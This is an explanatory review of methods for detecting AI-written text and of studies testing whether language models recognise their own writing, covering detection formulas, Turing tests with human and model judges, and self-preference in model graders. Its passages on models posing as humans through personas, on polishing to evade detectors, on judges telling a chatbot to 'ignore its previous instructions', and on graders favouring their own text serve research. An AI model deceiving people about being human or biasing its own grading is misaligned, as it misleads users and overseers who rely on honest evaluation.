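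When the model that wrote the text also scored it, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.955 on the same five base models, compared with 0.868 for average log-probability. Another model had to score text by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and DetectGPT's AUROC on that text was only 0.72. DetectGPT is also slow, because changing one word changes the context for every later word, and the scoring model has to process each altered copy from the beginning.

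### Fast-DetectGPT on a four-token text

Fast-DetectGPT makes the same comparison one token at a time. The text stays as it is, and at each position the program asks how probable the actual token was compared with other tokens the model might have put there. A single run of the model supplies all the probabilities. The score is

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}},$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ is the total log-probability that tokens drawn from the model's own predictions would have on average, and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of that total. The original program estimated both from 10,000 random draws, although one can also calculate them exactly.

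Here is the calculation for the text "Rain fell all night", with invented probabilities and at most two alternatives at each position:

| Token | Probability | Alternatives | Log-probability | Expected log-probability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.69 | −1.04 | 0.12 |
| fell | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.22 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| all | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.51 | −0.95 | 0.29 |
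| night | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.33 | 0.43 |
| Total | | | −1.53 | −2.82 | 1.15 |

The expected log-probability at each position is the model's entropy there with its sign reversed. The score for the whole text is

$$\frac{-1.53-(-2.82)}{\sqrt{1.15}}\approx 1.2,$$

so the text was 1.2 standard deviations more probable than the model expected. Now suppose the last word is "Tuesday", the alternative with a probability of 0.1. The expected values don't change, but the text's log-probability falls to −3.73 and the score to about −0.85. (Four tokens are far too few for a verdict either way.)

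The numerator is entropy minus surprise, summed over the text. A predictable recipe has little surprise but also little entropy, so it no longer looks machine-written. Bao, Zhao and colleagues had not expected such a simple combination to work so well. On their texts, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.505, which is about chance, and average log-probability reached 0.868. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.989, and 0.934 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. It ran about 340 times as fast as DetectGPT, taking four minutes instead of 22 hours on one set of texts.

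Those results come from an easy test by current standards. The generators were old, and most of the texts were generated from just the first 30 tokens of a human text, so they didn't depend on unusual requests that the detector couldn't see.

The researchers' explanation for the result is also incomplete. They suggest that a model favours likely words because it has learned from everyone's writing at once, whereas one person writes from particular meanings and intentions. But if a program samples from a model's unaltered probabilities, unlikely words appear as often as the model predicts. Such a text would score about zero on average when the same model scores it, because $\tilde{\mu}$ is defined as the average for such texts. In their test on news articles, human texts scored around zero and machine texts around 3, so the machine texts must have favoured likely tokens more strongly than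 the scoring model's probabilities do. Generation settings that discard unlikely tokens would have that effect, and post-training could too. The method might hardly work on text sampled from a base model without such settings.

### Binoculars and a second reader

Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two closely related models. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, describe its usual pair, the base model Falcon-7B and its assistant-tuned version. If $p$ is the assistant-tuned model and $q$ the base model, the score is

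$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The numerator is the log perplexity of the text under $p$. The denominator is the log cross-perplexity, which is the average negative log-probability that $p$ assigns to a next token $v$ drawn from $q$. It is high when the context allows many plausible next tokens. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

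With invented numbers, suppose that the scone recipe has a log-perplexity of 1.9 and a log cross-perplexity of 1.8, and the report about geese has 2.8 and 3.4. By perplexity alone, the recipe looks more machine-written. The ratios are 1.06 for the recipe and 0.82 for the report, so the report now correctly looks more machine-written. The correction is only partial, because a second model that has not seen the prompt will also give "geese" a low probability after "a tournament for", and the word still counts as evidence of a human author.

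Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are similar, except that Binoculars divides by the expected surprise and Fast-DetectGPT subtracts it. In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the two using Llama-3-8B and its assistant-tuned version. Over five test sets, Binoculars had an average AUROC of 0.901 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.896, compared with 0.804 for average log-probability.

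The choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice between these two formulas. On the same texts, Binoculars averaged 0.902 with a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.701 with a pair of 3-billion-parameter Qwen models.

### Failures on newer generators

Tang and colleagues ran the older methods on three collections with newer AI text. GEN, from Shan and colleagues, contains text by eight open models. DetectRL-X and HART mostly contain text by commercial chatbots, such as GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues scored every passage without its prompt and then tested their own method, context perturbation. The table shows AUROC.

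| Method | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.430 | 0.555 | 0.758 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, one model | 0.428 | 0.727 | 0.877 |
| Binoculars | 0.464 | 0.684 | 0.911 |
| Context perturbation | 0.942 | 0.919 | 0.983 |

On GEN, all three older methods did worse than guessing. The most extreme case was text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Falcon-7B gave this text a lower average log-probability than human text in about 97 of 100 random pairs, so detection by that measure had an AUROC of 0.028. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, the AUROC was 0.783.

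One could reverse the rule for GPT-OSS-20B, but it would then fail on GPT-OSS-120B, and people using a detector do not know in advance which model may have written the text.

### Context perturbation

Tang and colleagues change how much of the text the scoring model can see, instead of changing the text. The model predicts each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the token immediately before it. The gain from the earlier context is

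$$\Delta_t=\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p(x_t\mid x_{t-1}).$$

As with Fast-DetectGPT, the important step is to subtract what the model expects. If $\mu_t$ is the average gain over all possible next tokens, weighted by their full-context probabilities, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the gain, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_t(\Delta_t-\mu_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}.$$

For the last word of the text about rain, the model gives "night" a probability of 0.9 and "Tuesday" 0.1 after "Rain fell all". If it would give them 0.05 and 0.01 after "all" alone, the gains from the earlier context are 2.89 and 2.30 nats, and the expected gain is 0.9 × 2.89 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 2.83 nats. "Tuesday" counts as evidence of a human because its gain is 0.53 nats below the expected gain, even though the earlier context makes it ten times as likely.

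Without the subtraction, the AUROC on GEN dropped from 0.942 to 0.584. The researchers also split the score into a full-context part, which is essentially Fast-DetectGPT's numerator, and a short-context part. On GEN, the full-context part alone had an AUROC of 0.421 and the short-context part 0.928. Machine text in GEN was detectable mainly because it contained words that were unusually hard to predict from the word just before, which is nearly the opposite of the old idea that machine text uses the obvious word.

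With the false-positive rate held at 5%, context perturbation caught 80% of AI texts on GEN, 66% on DetectRL-X and 93% on HART. That is a great improvement on the older formulas, but the best trained detectors have much lower false-positive rates, at least on the texts that Desai and colleagues and Jabarian and Imas used. The method also fails in several ways:

- On GPT-OSS-20B it caught only 37% of texts at that rate, fewer than a rival method.
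- When AI models had edited 60–80% of a human draft, its AUROC for separating such drafts from fully AI-written text fell from 0.935 to 0.777.
- Deleting characters from the AI texts in DetectRL-X cut the share it caught from 66% to 21%, and having an AI polish them cut it to 45%. Having an AI expand them raised it to almost 100%.
- A cut-off chosen on English text to give 5% false positives gave 11.8% in Spanish. In Russian the same cut-off caught only 21% of AI texts.

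The scores depend more on who wrote the first draft than on who chose the final wording. On HART, which includes human drafts that an AI edited and AI drafts that a person or program made more human, the AUROC was 0.89 for the origin of the draft and 0.66 for the final wording. Such scores might suit a school that cares whether a student wrote the original essay better than a publisher looking for AI prose.

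### Restoring part of the missing prompt

Bao, Ren and colleagues try to make up for the missing prompt by adding a general one. Their method, EchoPrompt, puts the same short introduction before every passage. It tells the scoring model that it is a helpful AI assistant and that what follows is "the content you generated in response to a user's request". The score is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\big[\log p_{\text{inst}}(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big],$$

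where $c$ is the introduction, $p_{\text{inst}}$ an assistant-tuned model and $p_{\text{base}}$ its base model, which does not get the introduction. The base model corrects for how predictable the passage is as ordinary English.

EchoPrompt's average AUROC was 0.956 with the Llama-3-8B pair. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 82% of AI texts, compared with 73% for IRM, an earlier method that also compares an assistant-tuned model with its base version. EchoPrompt also separated ChatGPT's answers from human answers to the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.987, so it does not flag everything that reads like an answer.

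The introduction restores the chatbot's role but not the user's request, so it can't lead the scoring model to expect a particular topic, such as geese. The researchers argue that AI text retains a trace of being a response to a prompt, and that the introduction makes this trace easier to detect. A simpler explanation is that post-training raised the probability of the Assistant's style, and the introduction raises it further. The researchers' trials suggest that the exact wording has a limited effect. On a small development set, introductions describing an AI assistant had an average AUROC of 0.871, while strings of random characters still reached 0.799.

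Under both explanations, the method should be weaker on machine text that wasn't written by a chat assistant. On output from GPT-2, GPT-3 and other models that were continuing text instead of answering as a chatbot, the AUROC was 0.825. Short texts are also hard, with an AUROC of 0.758 for passages of up to 40 words. With Qwen2.5-3B and its base version as the scoring models, the average AUROC was 0.717, below the 0.746 that plain average log-probability achieved with the same pair.

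### A computable signal and a represented variable

These methods show that a language model's probabilities differ between human and machine text, even when nobody trained the model for detection, but not that the model represents who wrote the text. A spelling checker's error count would separate letters by young children from letters by adults quite well, though nothing inside the checker represents age. Similarly, people rather than the model chose the formulas above, decided whether a high score means human or machine, and set the cut-offs.

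A model represents author type only if it has an internal state that changes with the kind of author, across subjects and styles, and affects what it predicts next. A detection formula can work without one. Binoculars and EchoPrompt each combine the outputs of two separate networks, so neither network contains the score. Context perturbation requires predictions from a context that the model would not normally be given. The reversal between the two GPT-OSS models also counts against treating surprise as the model's own estimate of authorship, since Falcon-7B's estimate would then rate one model's text as more human than human writing.

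The one-model version of Fast-DetectGPT is a less clear case, because it needs only surprise and entropy, which a network could in principle track as it reads. Asvin G. and Lindsey found internal representations of both in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A model might use low surprise to recognise its own writing, but it could also represent both quantities without combining them into an estimate of who the author is.

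A smaller experiment in the EchoPrompt paper comes closer to testing the model's own predictions. Bao, Ren and colleagues gave base models passages with and without an introduction attributing them to an AI assistant, and measured how much the introduction changed the average log-probability per token. With the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, on one set of texts, the average rose by 0.0385 nats for machine text and fell by 0.0381 for human text. Over 300 tokens, an average gain of 0.0385 makes the whole text about 100,000 times as probable. The introduction therefore changes a base model's predictions in the right direction, which is necessary for a label for author type to work.

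The introduction may still only raise the probability the model gives to tidy, informative prose, whoever the author is. With the Qwen base models, human text usually became slightly more probable too, though by less than machine text. The researchers' trials on the small development set are also consistent with this explanation. Introductions that described the writer as a journalist or a professor had an average AUROC of 0.845, close to the 0.871 for those describing an AI assistant. But those trials scored the whole detector, including its assistant-tuned model, so they do not show how introductions describing a human author would affect a base model alone.

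## Writing like a human versus recognising machine text

A model that predicted human text perfectly could also write text that neither people nor the model itself could distinguish from human writing. Real models are imperfect, and they may be better at imitating human text or better at recognising machine text. The drift towards an AI author that Hubinger and colleagues describe happens only if a model is better at recognising than at imitating.

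### Checking and generating

Hubinger and colleagues think recognising machine text is probably easier than writing like a human, because some things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, but anyone who had them could confirm them with a single multiplication. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a moment.

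Suppose a language model is given the opening of a news report that announces the factors of RSA-2048. A genuine report would print the factors, but the model can't find them, so it prints plausible digits. Any reader can show that the report is fake by multiplying them. Milder cases are common, such as giving the total of a column of figures. A person can add up the figures before writing the total and correct it afterwards, but a model that writes one token after another, with no working beforehand, has to produce the total immediately.

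This argument has limits, because a network may never perform a check that is easy in principle. A computer can easily multiply two 300-digit numbers, but a network probably can't do so while predicting a token. Hubinger and colleagues also accept that generating may be easier than recognising for some kinds of problem. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and truthfully write that the result has exactly two prime factors, but a reader has no known quick way to tell that number from a product of three primes.

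Most machine-written prose differs from human writing mainly in its habits, and pretraining works against any habit the model can recognise. Suppose a predictor writes "in conclusion" in 30% of its essays, while people do so in 10% of theirs. If it has learned this difference, it can recognise its own essays slightly better than chance, but it can also improve its predictions by cutting the phrase's probability to a third. A well-trained predictor should therefore mainly keep the differences that it can't detect or can't correct as it writes.

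### A predictor that reads its own output

After a predictor has written a few pages, most of the text it is continuing is its own output, and if it recognises this, its task changes. If a person is writing a cake recipe, flour is a much more likely next ingredient than gravel, so the predictor should favour flour. But if the predictor is writing the recipe, the next ingredient is whatever it outputs, so either prediction would be correct. Since accuracy no longer favours one continuation over another, Hubinger and colleagues think it would be very hard to guarantee anything about the output.

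They doubt that developers can keep a capable model from noticing that it wrote the text. They would prefer a model that treats any context, whoever wrote it, as if it had appeared on the internet and predicts what would follow it there. Whether training produces such a model is uncertain. A base model may well behave this way by default, because pretraining doesn't train it to do anything else.

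Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only predicts its own output is useless. They worry more about two related failures that developers may have no commercial reason to fix. The model might start predicting the output of AI systems in general, or it might take into account how its predictions will affect the world.

### An upper limit on detection

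The similarity of human and machine text limits how well any reader can tell them apart, including the model that wrote the machine text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) express this limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* using the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of text. TV is the largest possible gap between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that a rule flags. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

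A detector with a false-positive rate of $f$ can therefore catch at most a share $f + \text{TV}$ of AI texts, and never more than all of them. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share caught against $f$, so

$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^1\min(f+\text{TV},\,1)\,df=1-\frac{(1-\text{TV})^2}{2}=\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
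|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Human and machine text are very different at a distance of 0.5, but a school that allowed only 1% false positives would still miss about half the AI essays. The best detector reaches the highest AUROC possible at a given distance for some pairs of distributions but not for others.

Sadasivan and colleagues' conclusion that detection will get harder depends on the assumption that better language models produce text closer to human text. Nobody can measure this distance directly for real text because there are too many possible texts. The researchers therefore trained small networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, where they could calculate the distance exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the source. For GPT-2, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced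 each token with its group. Measured this way, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text they were trained on.

However, using five groups hides most of what makes a style recognisable, and GPT-2 is a base model. Post-training has since made chatbots' writing less like human writing. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy in the tests by Desai and colleagues implies a distance of about 0.98 or more between the human texts and the fully AI-written ones.

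### More text and more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has several texts to work with, such as all the posts from a suspected bot account. Suppose a habit appears in 55% of a machine's posts and 45% of human posts, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance between machine and human posts is then 0.1, and the best possible AUROC for a single post is 0.55. Counting the habit over 25 posts raises the AUROC to about 0.76, over 100 posts to about 0.92, and over 400 to above 0.99.

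Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the distributions of human and machine text are identical, the total variation distance between collections of $n$ texts from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The number of texts needed to tell the two apart is roughly proportional to $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving TV quadruples the number needed. Longer texts help in the same way if each sentence counts as a sample.

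The main proof assumes that the samples are independent. Sentences in one essay share a subject and an author, so each adds less evidence than an independent sample would. The researchers extend the proof to dependent sentences, but it then requires more of them. Posts by one person are also not independent draws from everyone's writing. Someone who shows the habit in 60% of her posts will look more like a machine as the detector reads more of them.

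In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 when given one passage to 0.97 when given two from the same source. That is more than a second passage would normally add. If the scores of human and machine passages formed two equally wide bell curves, the AUROC would rise to only about 0.81. The researchers also rebuilt the training data into pairs, which may account for some of the gain.

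For the same reason, a predictor could come to recognise even a small flaw in its own imitation of people after enough pages.

### Generation without understanding

The RSA-2048 example concerns what is easier in principle. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, found nearly the opposite in real models, whose ability to produce good answers exceeded their ability to understand them. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. Each task had two forms, writing an answer or choosing the right one from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them.

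GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were about something else, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. The models also made mistakes about text they had just written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one.

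West and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for reproducing text and develops understanding only where understanding helps with this. They also point out that a model learns from many authors at once, which may favour getting the overall style right over the details.

Their hypothesis is that a person who wrote as well as the model would understand more, not that models are worse at understanding than at writing in any absolute sense. None of the tasks involved identifying who had written a text, and both models are now very old. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that writes fluently can judge writing equally well.

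### Turing tests with human judges

In a standard Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 such games, each up to five minutes long, played by 284 students and paid online participants. They told GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges identified it as the human in 73% of its games. They identified Llama-3.1-405B, with the same persona, as the human in 56%.

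Without the persona, the two models scored only 36% and 38%, although they were still instructed to convince the judge that they were human. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If its messages had been statistically identical to people's, they would have chosen it about half the time. They therefore noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because the persona fitted their idea of a person better than the real participants did.

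Most judges made small talk. The most accurate ones said something bizarre to see how the other side reacted, or tried a known trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. (With so few games, the judges could have had a modest advantage that did not show.)

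### Turing tests with model judges

Language models can also act as judges. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 transcripts of 500 earlier games, in which each judge had talked to either a person or a machine. The original judges were right 64.8% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. GPT-4 judged the most convincing GPT-4 chatbot to be human 70.9% of the time, but real people only 34.8%.

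Judging the conversations was difficult partly because the judges could not ask the questions themselves. People who only read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time. GPT-4 improved to 58% when it judged 50 transcripts in a row and could see its earlier verdicts, but that is 29 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in six.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) have since tested newer models in *Inverse Turing Bench*, using 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. For each pair, the model had to decide which conversation was with a person. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50% on average.

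| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9 | 95.8 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 57.6 |
| Original human judges | 54.6 | 68.5 | 39.9 |

GPT-4 scored 48.3% on the same pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small recent model, did no better. More reasoning made little difference to Opus 4.6, which scored 77.6% with none and 77.9% with the maximum. The persona had a much larger effect, reducing both of the best chatbots to slightly better than guessing, though they still did better than people.

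GPTZero, the commercial detector, was the most accurate overall at 89.4%, and the persona hardly affected its accuracy. But it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified as a machine every time. GPTZero apparently recognises the style of modern language models, while the chatbots can also recognise a machine from its odd behaviour.

The chatbot judges had one advantage over the human judges, which is that they are newer than the models they judged. Their training data may therefore include text by those models, and possibly the transcripts themselves, which Jones and Bergen had published.

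People have done better than models at telling humans from machines in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models judged recorded dialogues with an average accuracy of 45%, compared with 73% for people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several of the others called nearly every conversation human.

### Why the gap can run either way

A model can have the right probabilities and still produce text that is recognisably machine-written, because a separate program chooses the tokens. Suppose a perfect predictor gives the most likely token a probability of 0.6 at every step, and the program always picks that token. A text of 100 tokens then contains the most likely token at every step, which would happen in about one in $10^{22}$ human texts. The predictor could therefore recognise the text as machine-written.

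Post-training gives a model's default writing a recognisable style, but it also enables the model to answer questions about who wrote a text. A persona can hide much of that style, as GPT-4.5's rise from 36% to 73% shows. Developers can also use a model's skill as a judge to improve its writing, by training it to avoid the differences that a judge can describe. In *HAL* (2026), a language model judged the 557 pairs of conversations and gave 2,735 reasons for its verdicts. The researchers condensed these reasons into a list of human characteristics, as a step towards making models converse more like people.

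More text should make detection easier only if it contains useful evidence and the judge uses it. Hager and colleagues found no steady relationship between the length of a conversation and the judges' accuracy. In the earlier study by Rathi and colleagues, people who read the transcripts did worse on longer ones. The original judges could end a game early and may have done so when the answer was obvious, which would leave the hardest cases among the long transcripts.

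The wording of the question can reverse a model's answers. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave judges a short story about something like deception or irony, followed by a person's response and an AI's response. In some trials the judges had to pick the AI's response, and in others the human's. The table gives the judges' sensitivity, where 0 means guessing and a negative number means they usually picked the wrong response.

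| Judge | AI responses by | Asked for the AI response | Asked for the human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 tended to pick the longer response, whether the question asked which one was written by an AI or which one was written by a human. AI responses were usually longer, so this worked for the first question and failed for the second. GPT-5 used better clues, such as typos and dense punctuation, and interpreted them correctly for both questions.

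A simple classifier that used features such as length, typos and punctuation was 98% accurate on the pairs with GPT-4 and 93% accurate on those with GPT-5. People therefore did worse with GPT-5 mostly because they failed to use differences that were still there.

GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did and was also better at telling AI responses from human ones. But each model judged only its own responses against people's, so GPT-5 may have become better at detecting AI text in general, or only at recognising its own.

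## Tests of whether models recognise their own writing

A test of whether a model recognises its own writing, rather than AI writing in general, has to include text by other models. Several groups have run such tests since 2024, with results that seem to conflict. GPT-4 picked out its own news summaries 73.5% of the time, while ten newer models did little better than chance at choosing a text's author from a list. The tests differ mainly in who wrote the other texts and in whether the model sees one text at a time or several.

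### News summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three assistant-tuned models, Llama-2-7b-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model summary was one sentence or three to four short lines. They removed introductions such as "Here are some highlights" from the models' summaries and matched the punctuation of the human ones, so that formatting would not reveal the author.

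In the paired version of the test, a model received an article and two summaries and had to identify its own summary by answering "1" or "2". The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the probabilities the model gave the right answer. Averaged over this question and a similar one about quality, GPT-4 changed its choice of summary in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position.

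GPT-4's score of 73.5% covers comparisons with the two other models and with people. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's.

In the single version, the model saw one summary and had to say whether it had written it. The researchers again used probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of $p_{\text{own}}$ for its own summary and $p_{\text{other}}$ for another author's summary of the same article, its score is

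$$\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{own}}+p_{\text{other}}},$$

where 0.5 means that it can't tell them apart. Scores fell for all three models, and only GPT-4 could still distinguish authors to any useful degree. Yet GPT-4 was extremely reluctant to claim any summary, including its own, so a test that recorded only its answers could have missed this ability. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias.

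The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles. Both models' accuracy rose above 90%, and training on one news collection also improved accuracy on the other. The summaries therefore contained enough clues to identify their author. This doesn't show that the models used those clues before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning itself trained them to recognise their own text.

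Results also depend on the task. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with pairs of ten-sentence fables, in which GPT-4 scored below 50% and GPT-3.5 did better.

### Security questions

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted the security questions that companies use to check a customer's identity. They asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to write questions that would help them recognise their own answers. One question asked for an imaginary entity with three unusual powers, and another for the number of times the letter "e" appears in a sentence. All ten models then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers discarded answers in which a model named itself or its maker, and used no human answers.

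To put the three versions on one scale, they assume that a model gives every answer a score drawn from a bell curve and picks the highest. The curve for its own answer is shifted upwards by an amount $X$, which measures self-recognition. With two answers,

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An accuracy of 62% with two answers means a shift of about 0.43. The same shift gives an accuracy of about 31% with five answers, where guessing would score 20%.

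Some models scored over 90% on certain questions, but no more than five models scored above 70% on any one question. Models did no better on questions they had written themselves. Many successes depended on how an answer began. Claude 3 Opus often opened by saying that as an AI it could not help, and then helped, while Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user. With answers of up to 100 words, Opus picked its own answer 82% of the time when there was an introduction of this sort and 62% of the time when there was neither an introduction nor a refusal.

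Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly picking the best answer, whoever wrote it. Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5, given the same kind of choice, picked its own only about 30% of the time. The order in which models favoured one another's answers resembled public rankings of ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The results were also much the same when the researchers asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

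If two models rank answers in the same way, every success for one is a failure for the other, so their average accuracy is 50%. The first three rows of this table are invented:

| | Stronger model picks its own | Weaker model picks its own | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both pick the better answer | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both recognise their own | 80% | 80% | 80% |
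| Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 | 88% | 30% | 59% |

The real pair is closest to the second row, but its average is nine points higher than a shared ranking alone would produce. Opus's habitual introductions, which this comparison included, may explain the difference. Among short answers with no introduction or refusal, the ten models' accuracies ranged from 37% to 67% and averaged 50.5%, almost exactly the average expected from a shared ranking.

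The researchers suggest that preference training is responsible, because any excellent answer may resemble what this training taught the model to write. Developers probably also use raters with similar tastes, which would explain why different companies' models agree. However, the researchers did not independently measure the answers' quality, so "best" is inferred from the models' rankings elsewhere.

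### Self-preference

A model shows self-preference if it rates its own text above text by others that people consider equally good. This matters because developers often use one model to grade another. Panickssery and colleagues propose that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In their experiments, the versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

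The results of Davidson and colleagues suggest that a model's preference for its own text could cause its apparent self-recognition, rather than result from it. If a model answers "Which did you write?" by choosing the text it prefers, it will appear to recognise its own text whenever it prefers that text.

Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule this out, but only some of their checks help. Models did not generally prefer summaries written by fine-tuned models to those written before fine-tuning. This suggests that the training had not simply improved the summaries, but the models may still have considered quality when judging authorship. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same straight line, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning had not distorted the relationship.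 But the same line would also be expected if a model used a single judgement to answer both questions.

Their most direct evidence comes from a test that labelled each summary with an author, sometimes the wrong one. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. The texts stayed the same, so the labels must have changed the preference. The labels had no clear effect for the other collection or for Llama 2.

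A model may prefer its own writing without judging who wrote it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes self-preference as a tendency to give high marks to text that resembles what the model would write, in effect treating probability as quality. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, so it would favour that text even with no information about its author. If the model also used probability to answer questions about authorship, it would pass some tests of self-recognition too. Panickssery and colleagues would still count that as self-recognition, because their definition requires only that a model can distinguish its own text, not that it has a concept of itself.

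### Ten models and 1,000 texts

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. This produced two collections of 1,000 texts each. All the texts were written by AI, so the results don't show whether models can tell AI text from human text.

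Each model had to answer yes or no to "Did you generate this text?" for every text. Only a tenth of the texts were the model's own, so always answering "no" would give 90% accuracy. Average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones, and no model scored above 90.0%.

A model can have some skill at recognising its own writing even if its accuracy is below 90%. Suppose a model labels 40% of its own texts and 15% of the others as its own. It is correct about 40 of its own 100 texts and 765 of the other 900, so its accuracy is 80.5%, compared with 90% for always answering "no". But it is still nearly three times as likely to label a text as its own if it wrote it.

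Bai and colleagues therefore also report F1, which penalises both missed texts and false claims. Every model scored below 30%. That rules out good self-recognition, but the invented model would have an F1 of 29%, so a weak ability could have gone unnoticed. (A model that always answered "yes" would score 18%.)

Most models usually answered "no", and DeepSeek V3, Qwen3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 almost never answered "yes". GLM-4.5 answered "yes" to nearly half of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "no" to short texts but "yes" to long ones. The lowest accuracy on long texts, 11.4%, must be Gemini's, because a model can score that low only by wrongly answering "yes" to at least 786 of the 900 texts it didn't write. This change in Gemini's answers alone accounts for 4 to 8 points of the 10-point fall in average accuracy, so the fall is poor evidence that longer texts make self-recognition harder.

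In the second task, the models chose each text's author from a list of all ten models. Accuracy was between 10.3% and 10.9%, depending on text length, compared with 10% for guessing. The published margins of error, about two percentage points, are what 1,000 guesses would give, but the researchers collected 10,000 for each length. The guesses were not independent, since ten models judged the same texts. If they had been, 10.9% would be about three standard errors above chance. Even then, the advantage would be tiny.

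This score mostly measures whether a model can identify other models, because other models wrote nine in ten of the texts. A model would score exactly 10% if it always named itself or always named the same competitor. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves, and Bai and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as always doing so.

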